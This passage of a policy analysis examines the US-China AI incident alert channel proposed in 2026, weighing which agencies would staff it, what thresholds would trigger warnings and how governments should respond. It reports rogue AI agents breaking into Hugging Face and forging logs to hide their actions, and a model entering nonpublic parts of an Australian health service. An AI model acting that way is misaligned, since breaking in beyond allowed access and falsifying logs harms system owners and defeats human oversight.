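In September, Xi called for safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times. These public positions do not fit the assumption, shared by both main readings, that China is the side holding back. Xi's words imposed nothing on Chinese companies, and he might have been less enthusiastic about a detailed American proposal. But Washington does not seem to have made one that would have required China to restrict its models. Its reported ideas included monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks together and asking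 laboratories in both countries to "police themselves". It is hard to tell how far fragmentation limits Chinese commitments when Washington is not asking for very demanding ones.

### What the incident channel still lacks

The incident channel is the most practical result of the 2026 talks. Unlike the promise about nuclear weapons, it would give agencies on both sides work to do. According to Stan, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security before the September summit. But EconoTimes found that, by mid-November, the two governments had not publicly explained who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or how a government should respond to an alert.

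Beijing would have to choose which agency's staff would receive warnings. CNCERT, the cybersecurity response center under the CAC, would probably understand a technical warning best, but the CAC seldom deals with foreign officials. The MFA knows how to talk to Washington but would have to ask others what the warning meant. He Lifeng's staff could reach senior leaders, but a trade office is poorly suited to handling an urgent overnight report of an escaped model. The Americans would face a similar choice among the Treasury, the State Department and the model testers at Commerce.

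Thresholds for warning the other government are harder to agree on. In July, nearly 700 rogue AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers around the world, and forged logs to hide what they had done. Washington might have decided that it did not need to tell Beijing if the channel covered only threats to national security, but a warning would have been due if it covered any serious loss of control. EconoTimes reports that another OpenAI model entered nonpublic parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. The two governments have not said whether the channel covers accidents in other countries.

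Governments also cannot warn each other about incidents they do not know about. OpenAI and outside researchers described the Hugging Face attack publicly in late August, more than three weeks after it happened. For a channel to be useful, companies would need to report incidents quickly to their own governments, and the other government would need an official to receive the warning.

The most dangerous gap may be that the required response is undefined. If American officials warned Beijing that AI agents had escaped from a US laboratory and were attacking Chinese servers, Beijing could treat this as an accident and ask for help, or suspect the warning was cover for a deliberate attack. Washington could support its account with technical details, but these might reveal what the model can do.

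In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that one side could misread a technical event as an attack if the two countries lack shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that cooperation might start with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

Of these gaps, staffing is the best test of whether fragmentation really constrains Beijing. Beijing might refuse a threshold or a required response for reasons unrelated to its agencies, since either would limit what it could keep secret. Naming an office reveals almost nothing and barely limits China's choices. If Washington named its own office and Beijing still could not name one months after Xi had approved the channel, the most likely explanation would be rivalry or confusion among the Chinese agencies. But the Americans do not appear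 to have named theirs either.

At their next meeting, planned for mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, Trump and Xi could tell their governments to fill these gaps. Reuters expects the meeting to cover import duties and the tariff truce.
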